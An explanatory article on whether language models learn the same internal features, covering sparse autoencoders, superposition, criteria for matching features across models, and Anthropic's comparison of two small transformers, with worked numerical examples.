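# Universality of learned features across language models: evidence from sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

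## What is a feature, and how does a sparse dictionary extract one?

The universality of features is the hypothesis that different neural networks learn to use the same internal units when they are trained on similar data. Researchers test it in language models mainly with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler parts called features, and crosscoders, which do this for two or more models at once. Many features have a meaning that a person can put into words, such as one that responds to Arabic script and another that responds to mistakes in computer code. If separate models share their features, much of what researchers learn by analyzing one model will apply to the next, whereas otherwise they have to start again with each model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer what a network computes.

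### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads its input from this stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for each token that could come next.

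A model's activation at a given layer and token is the vector it computes there. In an MLP layer, each entry of this vector belongs to one neuron, so it seems natural to ask what each neuron responds to. The residual stream has no comparable units. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Its third entry, for example, therefore has no meaning of its own and does not correspond to the third entry in another model's residual stream.

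Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and we can infer little about what the model is processing from the fact that it is active. One author rated the interpretability of both neurons and the units extracted by the study's new method on a scale up to 14, without knowing which he was rating. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form even a hypothesis about it.

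### Superposition

One explanation is that a network has more to represent than it has neurons. The residual stream illustrates this shortage. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a model gives each of its underlying features its own direction, and those directions may overlap slightly, it can therefore represent far more than n features. The hypothesis that networks do this is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one underlying feature is active, those with overlapping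 directions seem slightly active as well. Interference does little harm if each underlying feature is active only rarely, because overlapping ones are then seldom active at the same time and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed superposition in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

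The picture relies on a second hypothesis, that features are directions. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of direction vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single line.

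Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that they also appear when orthogonal feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both.

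### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of directions from a large set, with only a few active at once, it might be possible to recover both the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. Working out thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers is possible only because nearly all the strengths are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates dictionary learning with little compute, using a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. From here on, "feature" means a unit that such a dictionary has learned, which may or may not match an underlying feature of the model.

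The SAE of Bricken and colleagues starts with an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It subtracts a fixed offset b_d, multiplies the result by a matrix W_e with one row per feature, and adds a bias b_e for each feature. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_m(x)d_m

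Each dᵢ is a decoder vector, the direction that feature i adds when it is active. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower a loss with two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the strengths:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

For example, suppose the activation is x = (−0.2, 2.6) and the dictionary has three features for these two dimensions, with decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of W_e equal the decoder vectors, b_d = (1, 1), and b_e is −0.1 for every feature.

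Subtracting b_d from x gives (−1.2, 1.6). Multiplying by W_e gives −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, and adding b_e gives −1.3, 1.9 and −0.66. After ReLU the strengths are 0, 1.9 and 0, so only the second feature is active. The reconstruction is (1, 1) + 1.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.14, 2.52), close to x, with a squared error of 0.01. ReLU removed the two negative values, which are the interference described in the last section. Without ReLU, they would have entered the sum and moved the reconstruction to about (−1.04, 3.05).

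At full size, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from the same 512 neurons. In the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely, the features received a median score of 12 from the same rater who had given the median neuron a 0. The rater scored each feature one band of activation strength at a time, and the sample included only 162 features and neurons in total. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages.

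The reconstructions lose some of the information in the activations. When the team replaced the MLP layer's activations with that dictionary's output, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. The loss was more serious at larger scale. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

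### L1, TopK and BatchTopK

The loss above uses an L1 penalty, which is λ times the total strength of the active features. Researchers want a small number of active features, and total strength is only a proxy for that number. Penalizing strength also biases the result. In the example, with λ = 0.2, a strength of 2.0 would reconstruct x perfectly but give a loss of 0.40, while a strength of 1.9 gives 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39. Training therefore settles on a strength that is slightly too low, a bias known as shrinkage.

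Another weakness of L1 is that training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its decoder vector. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, let the length vary and penalized strength times length instead.

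TopK drops the L1 penalty and trains on squared error alone. For each token, the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Gao and colleagues tested whether this removes shrinkage by freezing the set of active features in trained SAEs and searching for the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths in the L1 dictionaries, but not in the TopK dictionaries. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k features, however much or little there is to encode.

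*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so each token keeps k on average but can keep more or fewer. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with strengths 5, 4, 3 and 0.2, and the other with 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first, and only the strength of 2 for the second. In the formal comparison in *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK in effect penalizes activity at a separate rate for each token, while BatchTopK uses one rate for the whole batch.

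So during training, a token's active features depend on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate from the smallest strengths kept in a number of batches. In their dictionaries, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. With an average of 32 active features per token, reconstruction was better than with TopK on both models they tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They did not measure whether the features were easier to interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still applies the rule to all its SAEs.

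### Feature splitting

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects the features it extracts. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature dictionary, one feature was active on all base64 text. In the 4,096-feature dictionary for the same model, three features each covered part of it, and at 16,384 there were many more. This division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting.

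One of the three features responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature gave much less weight to another digit as the next token, which makes sense because two neighbouring digits would normally have formed a single token. The third feature looked like noise until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It picked out base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text, a distinction the team had not been looking for.

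*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, and that a smaller one returns a coarser summary of them, though it allows that a "correct" number of features may not exist. As a dictionary grows, some features split and merge at the same time instead of simply branching into finer ones. This complicates comparisons between two models, because a feature with no counterpart in the other model's dictionary may only mean that the two dictionaries divide the same concepts differently.

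### Steering, base models and fine-tuned models

An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, so a feature's effect on the model's output is an independent check on its meaning. In steering, researchers add or subtract a feature's direction while the model runs and see what changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code made the model produce an invented error message for correct code. When the same feature was forced far below zero on code with a misspelled variable, the model gave the output that the code would have had without the mistake.

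Claude 3 Sonnet was a fine-tuned model. To make a chat assistant, developers usually first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, so that it continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further, for example on conversations, to get the fine-tuned model. Because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, the two share an architecture and a history, unlike models trained separately. Templeton and colleagues mention that their method also works on the base model.

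### Part of the model or a description of it?

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's behavior, but not that the direction is one of the model's own parts. Bricken and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from the text's by training a dictionary on a version of their transformer with shuffled weights. Most of the interpretable features in that dictionary responded to single tokens, and the others made little sense, so training the transformer had evidently put structure into the activations that the text alone does not supply. But interpretable features are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Repeated training on the same model also does not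 always produce the same dictionary.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues, in the toy-model paper, thought it too broad to count any function of the input as a feature, and too narrow to count only concepts that people can understand. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. This definition also makes recurrence across networks part of what a feature is, so testing for universality also tests whether features exist in this sense. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They said they were agnostic, though similar features had appeared in a second model, which suggested to them that features have "some existence beyond individual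 models".

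## What does it mean for a feature to be universal?

The claim that separate networks learn the same features is older than sparse autoencoders, and researchers first tested it on the neurons of image classifiers. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. All four reached about 59% accuracy. The team then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activity correlated best with it over a large set of images. Some neurons had almost perfect counterparts, but 17% of those in the first layer and 92% of those in the fourth had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

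Pairing neurons one by one can understate how much two networks have in common. Li and colleagues imagine one network that represents human faces with six neurons and another that uses five. One neuron then has no partner, although both networks represent the same thing. So they also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons out of 256 predicted almost as well as all 256. They concluded that the networks had learned the same small subspaces but divided them up differently, much as dictionaries of different sizes do when features split.

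Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated the hypothesis in its usual form: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.) In four vision architectures, they found curve detectors, which respond to curves at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such simple features were the exception or the rule. They wrote that researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, but would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year" if it mostly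 failed.

Bricken and colleagues extended the question to language models, where so many neurons are polysemantic that we learn little from matching them. They instead compared dictionary features across two small transformers and found that the features matched more closely than the neurons did.

### Four meanings of "the same feature"

Separately trained models share no components, so researchers can't look up one model's feature in another. To compare features across models, they need a criterion for when two features count as the same, and they have used at least four.

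Researchers most often count two features as the same if they are active on the same inputs. They run both models on the same text and compute the activation correlation, which measures how closely the strengths of the two features rise and fall together from token to token. Suppose a feature in one model has strengths (0, 0, 4, 0, 2) on five tokens, and a feature in the other has (0, 0, 8, 0, 4). Their correlation is 1 despite the doubling. The doubling shouldn't matter, because a dictionary can double a feature's strengths and halve the length of its decoder vector without changing what the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

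We can also compare the first feature with one whose strengths are (0, 0, 4, 0, 0). The means are 1.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the deviations from these means token by token and adding up gives 11.2, and the squared deviations add up to 12.8 for each feature, so the correlation is 11.2 / 12.8 = 0.875. The correlation is high even though the second feature is inactive on one of the two tokens where the first is active, because the first feature is only weakly active on that token. If its strength there had been 4, the correlation would have been 0.61. Two features can therefore have a high correlation when one is active on fewer tokens, as long as they agree on the strongest examples.

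Olah and colleagues had a related worry that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly on ordinary photographs, though they detect different things. Only unusual inputs, such as a fur coat, would separate them. In language models, matching features by correlation also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models with the same tokenizer.

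Alternatively, two features are the same if they have the same effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer this effect is easy to approximate, because each feature raises or lowers the score of every next token by a fixed amount per unit of activation. Bricken and colleagues call these amounts logit weights. They found a pair of features, one in each model, that were active on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

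This is because the only useful thing either feature did was predict the full stop that follows "pone". Their weights on all the other tokens were interference, and probably harmless, since those tokens were already very unlikely. When the team instead multiplied each feature's strength by its weight on the token that came next, similarity in effect and similarity in activity largely agreed across the dictionary. A deeper model has no such fixed list of weights, because later layers transform whatever a feature adds, so researchers have to change the feature and measure what happens.

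Under the geometric criterion that Lan and colleagues propose, two models must arrange their features alike, but they may give each feature a different direction. For example, the features for months might lie at the same distances from one another in both models. Lan and colleagues first pair features by activation correlation and then test whether the paired sets have similar geometry. They report similar geometry for many pairs of layers. The criterion applies only to sets of features, since a single direction has no arrangement. It can also give a different result from the first criterion. In some of their comparisons, the paired features had a moderate correlation of around 0.6, but their geometric similarity was close to zero.

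The strictest criterion is that two features have the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This measure works well for two dictionaries trained on the same layer of one model, but it fails between separately trained models. The crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) therefore match features by the inputs that activate them and let the directions differ.

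### Why directions do not carry over

The residual stream has no preferred axes, as the last section mentioned. The argument is short enough to give in full. Let x be the vector in the stream, and let a layer add F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x) to it, where W_in reads from the stream, W_out writes to it, and σ is whatever nonlinear step lies between. Let Q be a rotation, or more exactly an orthogonal matrix, which means that multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ returns every vector to where it began. Now build a twin of the model in three steps:

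1. Multiply every token's initial vector by Q, so that the stream holds Qx instead of x.
2. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ. The layer then computes W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, so the nonlinear step receives exactly the same numbers as before.
3. Replace W_out with Q W_out. The layer now adds QF(x), and the stream becomes Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old stream rotated.

The same holds at every layer, and multiplying the final matrix by Qᵀ undoes the rotation before the model computes its scores. The rotated copy therefore gives the same output as the original for every input.

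One complication is that most models normalize the stream's vector before a layer reads it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation does not change, and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which does depend on the axes. But these scales can move into W_in, because scaling the entries and then multiplying by a matrix is the same as multiplying by one adjusted matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, and that step can move into the matrices that write to the stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved the result in this form in *SliceGPT*. Their aim was to save computing power, not to study universality, and they rotate models so that the least important dimensions line up with the axes and can be cut off.

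In two dimensions, a quarter turn takes (a, b) to (−b, a). Suppose a model has one feature with direction (1, 0) and another with direction (0.6, 0.8). In its rotated twin, they point along (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the first feature and its copy is 0, so they are unrelated by the fourth criterion, although they are active on the same tokens and serve the same function. Within each model, the cosine between the two features is 0.6. Rotation preserves these geometric relations, which is why Lan and colleagues chose measures that rotation does not affect.

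Every rotated twin has the same training loss, so nothing makes two training runs end in the same orientation. Neurons in an MLP layer can swap places, as Li and colleagues point out, but they cannot rotate, because the nonlinear step acts on each one separately. Models of different sizes often have streams of different widths, such as 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, in which case the cosine is undefined. A base model and its fine-tuned version are the main exception, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's orientation.

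The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* shows the problem in practice. It summarizes McCann (2026), *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a study of nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one model and applied it to the others. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation, was negative from about the second layer onward. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 when McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer. The fitted rotations looked like random ones.

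The study provides less evidence about individual features than its title suggests. After the rotation, a feature's strengths in two models correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer. In a much smaller model that McCann also tested, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. Good reconstruction therefore shows mainly that two sets of activations have a similar overall shape.

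McCann also misdescribes earlier work. Both the post and the paper present a cosine above 0.9 between decoder vectors as the field's standard evidence for universality, and cite Bricken and colleagues for it. But Bricken and colleagues compared activation correlations and logit weights. The post also lists Lan and colleagues, who designed their method around the rotation problem.

McCann reports cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between the Pythia dictionaries, which are hard to reconcile with the main result. If the orientations differ by a random rotation, so should the decoder vectors, and a feature's best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The reported cosines may be high because the dictionaries started from the same random decoder vectors and training barely moved them. Whatever the cause, a high cosine between separately trained models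 is a reason to check the dictionaries before concluding anything about the models.

### How much has to change?

Claims of universality also differ in scope. The table starts with the narrowest.

| What changes | What usually stays the same | What recurrence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the dictionary | The model and the text | The feature does not depend on the dictionary's random start |
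| Seed of the model | Architecture and training data | It does not depend on the model's random start |
| Size of the model | Model family and training data | It does not need one particular capacity |
| Training data | Architecture | It is not peculiar to one body of text |
| Architecture | Little beyond language itself | It does not come from one design |

Bricken and colleagues changed the seeds of both the model and the dictionary and kept everything else the same. They called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". To argue for broader universality, they pointed to similar features in the literature, such as detectors for base64, German and French, but these were resemblances they had noticed, not a systematic count.

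Most comparisons change several things at once. Two generations of a commercial model, for example, can differ in size, data and design, which makes a match stronger evidence of universality but a mismatch harder to explain. Comparisons between models also need a baseline from two dictionaries trained on the *same* model. If those dictionaries share only some of their features, a similar level of disagreement between two models is not evidence that the models differ.

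### Some shared features or one shared list?

People who say that features are universal may mean that some features recur across models, or that all models draw their features from one finite list. A single well-documented feature found in two models is enough to establish the first claim. A periodic table of features would require the second, which matching pairs can't establish, however many are found, because it also covers features without a match.

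Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to make the idea of a fixed list precise. They assume that a model's activation on a text x is f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are M directions and z(x) gives the strengths of M "atomic" features, at most K of them active at once. They prove that if the texts are varied enough to bring out every combination of K features, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active features per text, and any dictionary with fewer entries must sometimes use at least twice as many.

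They give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which requires a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". The person then has as many words as someone who uses "tree" and "sidewalk", but needs two words instead of one to describe the tree.

The theory also explains why dictionaries differ. Peng and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers atomic features, starting with the most frequent in its training text. Dictionaries trained on different texts should therefore share the features that are frequent in both. To test this, they trained dictionaries on five kinds of text, using two models that turn a passage into a single vector. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their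 features. For principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

This is evidence that one model has a stable list, but not that two models have the same list, because the theorem takes f as given and applies to each model separately. For two models to share a list, the second would have to satisfy f₂(x) = A₂z(x), with its own directions but the same z. The items on the shared list are then patterns of activity over texts, which is the first of the four criteria. If A₂ is a rotated copy of A, the geometry matches as well, but the equation doesn't require this. Each model also doesn't need to have the whole list, as a small one might represent only the more common entries. This makes the claim hard to refute with a mismatch, since a missing feature may be too rare for the dictionary to capture or for the model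 to represent.

### Does recurrence make a feature real?

Because features recur across models, Bricken and colleagues suggested that they exist beyond individual models. One would expect this recurrence if models really hold a discrete set of underlying features in superposition, and it would be surprising otherwise. But they add that the features might still come from the dictionary learning process, as long as it produces them consistently.

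Similar features found in two models may come from the SAEs rather than from the models themselves. Two SAEs trained with the same loss on activations from the same text both prefer descriptions with few active features, so they could impose the same divisions on activations that have no such divisions of their own. A different extraction method could rule this out, but using the same kind of SAE on more models cannot.

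If two models learn a feature for Arabic script because both read Arabic, the feature is as real as any other, though the claim of universality may extend only to models trained on similar data. A more serious problem for the claim is that a shared feature might not come from training at all. Activations carry information about the current token even in an untrained network, so a dictionary could find a feature for a common word in any network that processes the text. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on random transformers produced features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The features from random transformers tended to respond to single tokens, however, as did those in Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights.

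Lan and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing dictionaries from Pythia-70m with dictionaries from a copy in which all weights except the token vectors were random. The geometric similarity was very low, and only about 1% of feature pairs passed their filters, which drop pairs that respond to punctuation or have no top tokens in common. They conclude that their method picks up structure that the model has learned. However, the dictionaries they trained for this test were poor, which weakens the evidence. Even between trained models, only 2% to 4% of pairs from such dictionaries passed the filters, compared with 20% to 30% for public dictionaries trained on about 80 times as much text. A more direct control would compare two random networks, since any matching features would come only from the text and the method.

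Conversely, a feature found in only one model, like the neurons without counterparts in Li and colleagues' image classifiers, may still affect that model's output. Steering can test for this without a second model.

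## What did Anthropic find when it compared two small transformers?

Most of *Towards Monosemanticity* is about a single one-layer transformer, which Bricken and colleagues call A. They trained a second one, B, mainly to find out whether the features they extracted from A also appeared in B.

### The two models and their dictionaries

Each transformer has one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The team trained both on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, with identical settings except for the random seed. They then trained pairs of dictionaries of many sizes on the MLP activations, with one dictionary per model in each pair. The two dictionaries in a pair had the same settings but learned from activations on different tokens. The main comparison is between the dictionaries A/1 and B/1, which have 4,096 features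 each. The label A/1/3450 refers to feature 3450 in A/1.

In A/1, 168 features were inactive on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team considered the very rare features an artifact of training the dictionary. They dropped both groups from their later analyses, which left 3,636 features.

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the work on another one-layer model and came to a different view. More than half of his features activated very rarely, and nearly all of these had similar encoder weights. The same direction reappeared when he trained autoencoders with other random seeds, which suggested to him that it was a property of the model, but he could not work out what it meant.

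### How well did the features match?

For each feature in A/1, the team found the feature in B/1 whose activations correlated most strongly with it. The median of these correlations was 0.72. When the team matched the two transformers' neurons the same way, the median was 0.46.

Superposition would produce such a gap. Suppose both models have features for Arabic, Korean and Russian text, all equally rare. One neuron in A responds to Arabic and Korean, and the closest neuron in B responds to Arabic and Russian. The features match perfectly, but the correlation between the two neurons is only about 0.5, because half of each neuron's activity has no counterpart in the other. On this reading, the two models learned the same features but combined them in neurons differently.

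Two features with a correlation of 0.72 can still differ a lot. For example, if a rare feature in one model is active on all the same tokens as its partner in the other model and on as many again, and each has a constant strength when active, their correlation is the square root of ½, or about 0.71. A typical pair in the experiment could therefore be a feature for a whole topic and a feature for half of it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weaker matches may arise because the dictionaries split the same broad features in different ways, or because the models learned different underlying features. The correlations alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

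### Similar activity, different weights

To compare what the features do, the team computed each feature's logit weights, which are its effects on the scores of possible next tokens. They multiplied the feature's decoder vector by the MLP layer's output weights and then by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, approximating the normalization step in between. Logit weight similarity is the correlation between two features' logit weights across the vocabulary.

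The Arabic script feature in A/1 has a close match in B/1, with an activation correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their logit weights is only 0.23. Both features give high weights to Arabic tokens, which cluster in the top right corner of a scatter plot with one axis for each model. The rest of the vocabulary forms a cloud around zero, with little correlation between the models. The overall correlation is low because this cloud contains far more tokens than the Arabic cluster.

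For example, suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and both features give a weight of 10 to the same 150 tokens. All other weights are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 150 tokens add 150 × 100 = 15,000 to the sum of products, and the noise adds roughly nothing. But the noise adds about 50,000 to each feature's sum of squares, bringing it to about 65,000. The correlation is therefore about 15,000 / 65,000 = 0.23, even though the features agree perfectly on the 150 tokens that matter.

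With one important token instead of 150, the same calculation gives 100 / 50,100, or 0.002. Even a slight negative correlation in the noise would make the total negative. The PLOS ONE features from the last section are an example. The only token they both weight highly is the full stop that follows "pone", and their logit weights are negatively correlated although their activations have a correlation of 0.98.

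Bricken and colleagues attribute the noise in both pairs to interference that probably does little harm. It might be best if all the unimportant weights were zero, but this isn't possible because there are too few dimensions for the features that share them.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern in networks where they knew which weights the task required. Each network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own output, but because the features' directions overlap, each also has unwanted weights on other outputs. In two networks trained from different seeds, the required weights were clearly positive in both, while the unwanted weights in one were independent of those in the other. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the plots then looked more like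 those from the language models, so the resemblance is partly a result of that choice. In a fully trained pair, the required weights agreed perfectly and the unwanted ones still did not. They describe the note as very preliminary.

There is more direct evidence that large weights can be irrelevant. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied another one-layer transformer. For a weight w that connects a source of strength s to an output token with probability p, they estimate the effect on the model's predictions as

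effect ≈ ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

The same weight has 250,000 times less effect on a token with a probability of one in a million than on one with a probability of one half, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about a millionth. In their model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight had about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from "IN". One feature that responded to word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic tokens.

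When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of all such connections in the model, its loss rose by only about 0.01, from 3.38. This supports the explanation for the PLOS ONE pair. However, some of the weights they tested made predictions measurably worse, so interference is not always harmless.

### Attribution similarity

The team therefore needed a measure that gives weight only to tokens that matter. They could have removed each feature in turn and recorded how the model's predictions changed on every token, but they judged this too expensive. Instead, they used the product of strength and logit weight that the last section mentioned. If feature i has strength fᵢ(tⱼ) on token tⱼ, and its logit weight for the following token is vᵢ(tⱼ₊₁), its attribution score at that position is

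aᵢ(j) = fᵢ(tⱼ) × vᵢ(tⱼ₊₁)

Attribution similarity is the correlation between two features' scores over a random sample of positions. Suppose a feature in A has strengths (4, 0, 2) on three tokens and its partner in B has (5, 0, 2.5). The tokens that come next are a full stop, "of" and another full stop, and the logit weights for a full stop are 3 in A and 2 in B. Multiplying each strength by the weight for the next token gives scores of (12, 0, 6) and (10, 0, 5), which have a correlation of 1. The weights for "of" make no difference because neither feature is active before it, and the weights for the thousands of tokens that never come next are not used.

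Because attribution similarity largely agreed with activation similarity, the team concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for similarity in both activity and effect, at least in one-layer models. Some agreement is guaranteed because the attribution score includes activation strength as a factor, so two features that are inactive on the same tokens both score zero there. The two measures could still have disagreed if matched features had given opposite weights to the tokens that followed.

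### Features the team studied individually

Before comparing whole dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues examined four features in detail and looked for a counterpart to each in B/1. For each feature, they also wrote a simple statistical rule that scores how likely text is to belong to the feature's category. The rule for DNA, for example, treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G.

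| Feature in A/1 | Correlation with best match in B/1 | Correlation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Base64 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 |

In every case, the feature in A is more similar to its counterpart in B than to the rule. This is partly because the rules are crude. The DNA rule misses sequences with spaces, which activate the feature, and the base64 rule accepts hexadecimal strings, for which A/1 has a separate feature. The rules for Arabic and DNA also give only a yes or no, while a feature's strength varies. But the counterparts evidently have more in common than the label "DNA" or "base64" captures.

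The base64 and Hebrew features matched neurons in their own model, A, much less closely than they matched features in the separately trained model. The neuron most correlated with the base64 feature had a correlation of 0.18, and the one most correlated with the Hebrew feature had a correlation of 0.1.

These four features are not typical. The team chose them because their categories are easy to define, and all four correlations are well above the median of 0.72. The team also found the base64 feature so regularly that they began to use its presence as a sign that a dictionary had trained properly. If they adjusted or discarded runs without it, its recurrence in the remaining ones would be less surprising.

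### How much do the medians show?

Chance cannot explain a correlation of 0.72, even though picking the best of thousands of candidates favours high correlations. The team measured correlations for the Arabic feature over about 41 million tokens. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would be active on about 4,100 of these tokens, and on average both would be active on fewer than one. Even a candidate that happened to overlap on five tokens would have a correlation of only about 0.001.

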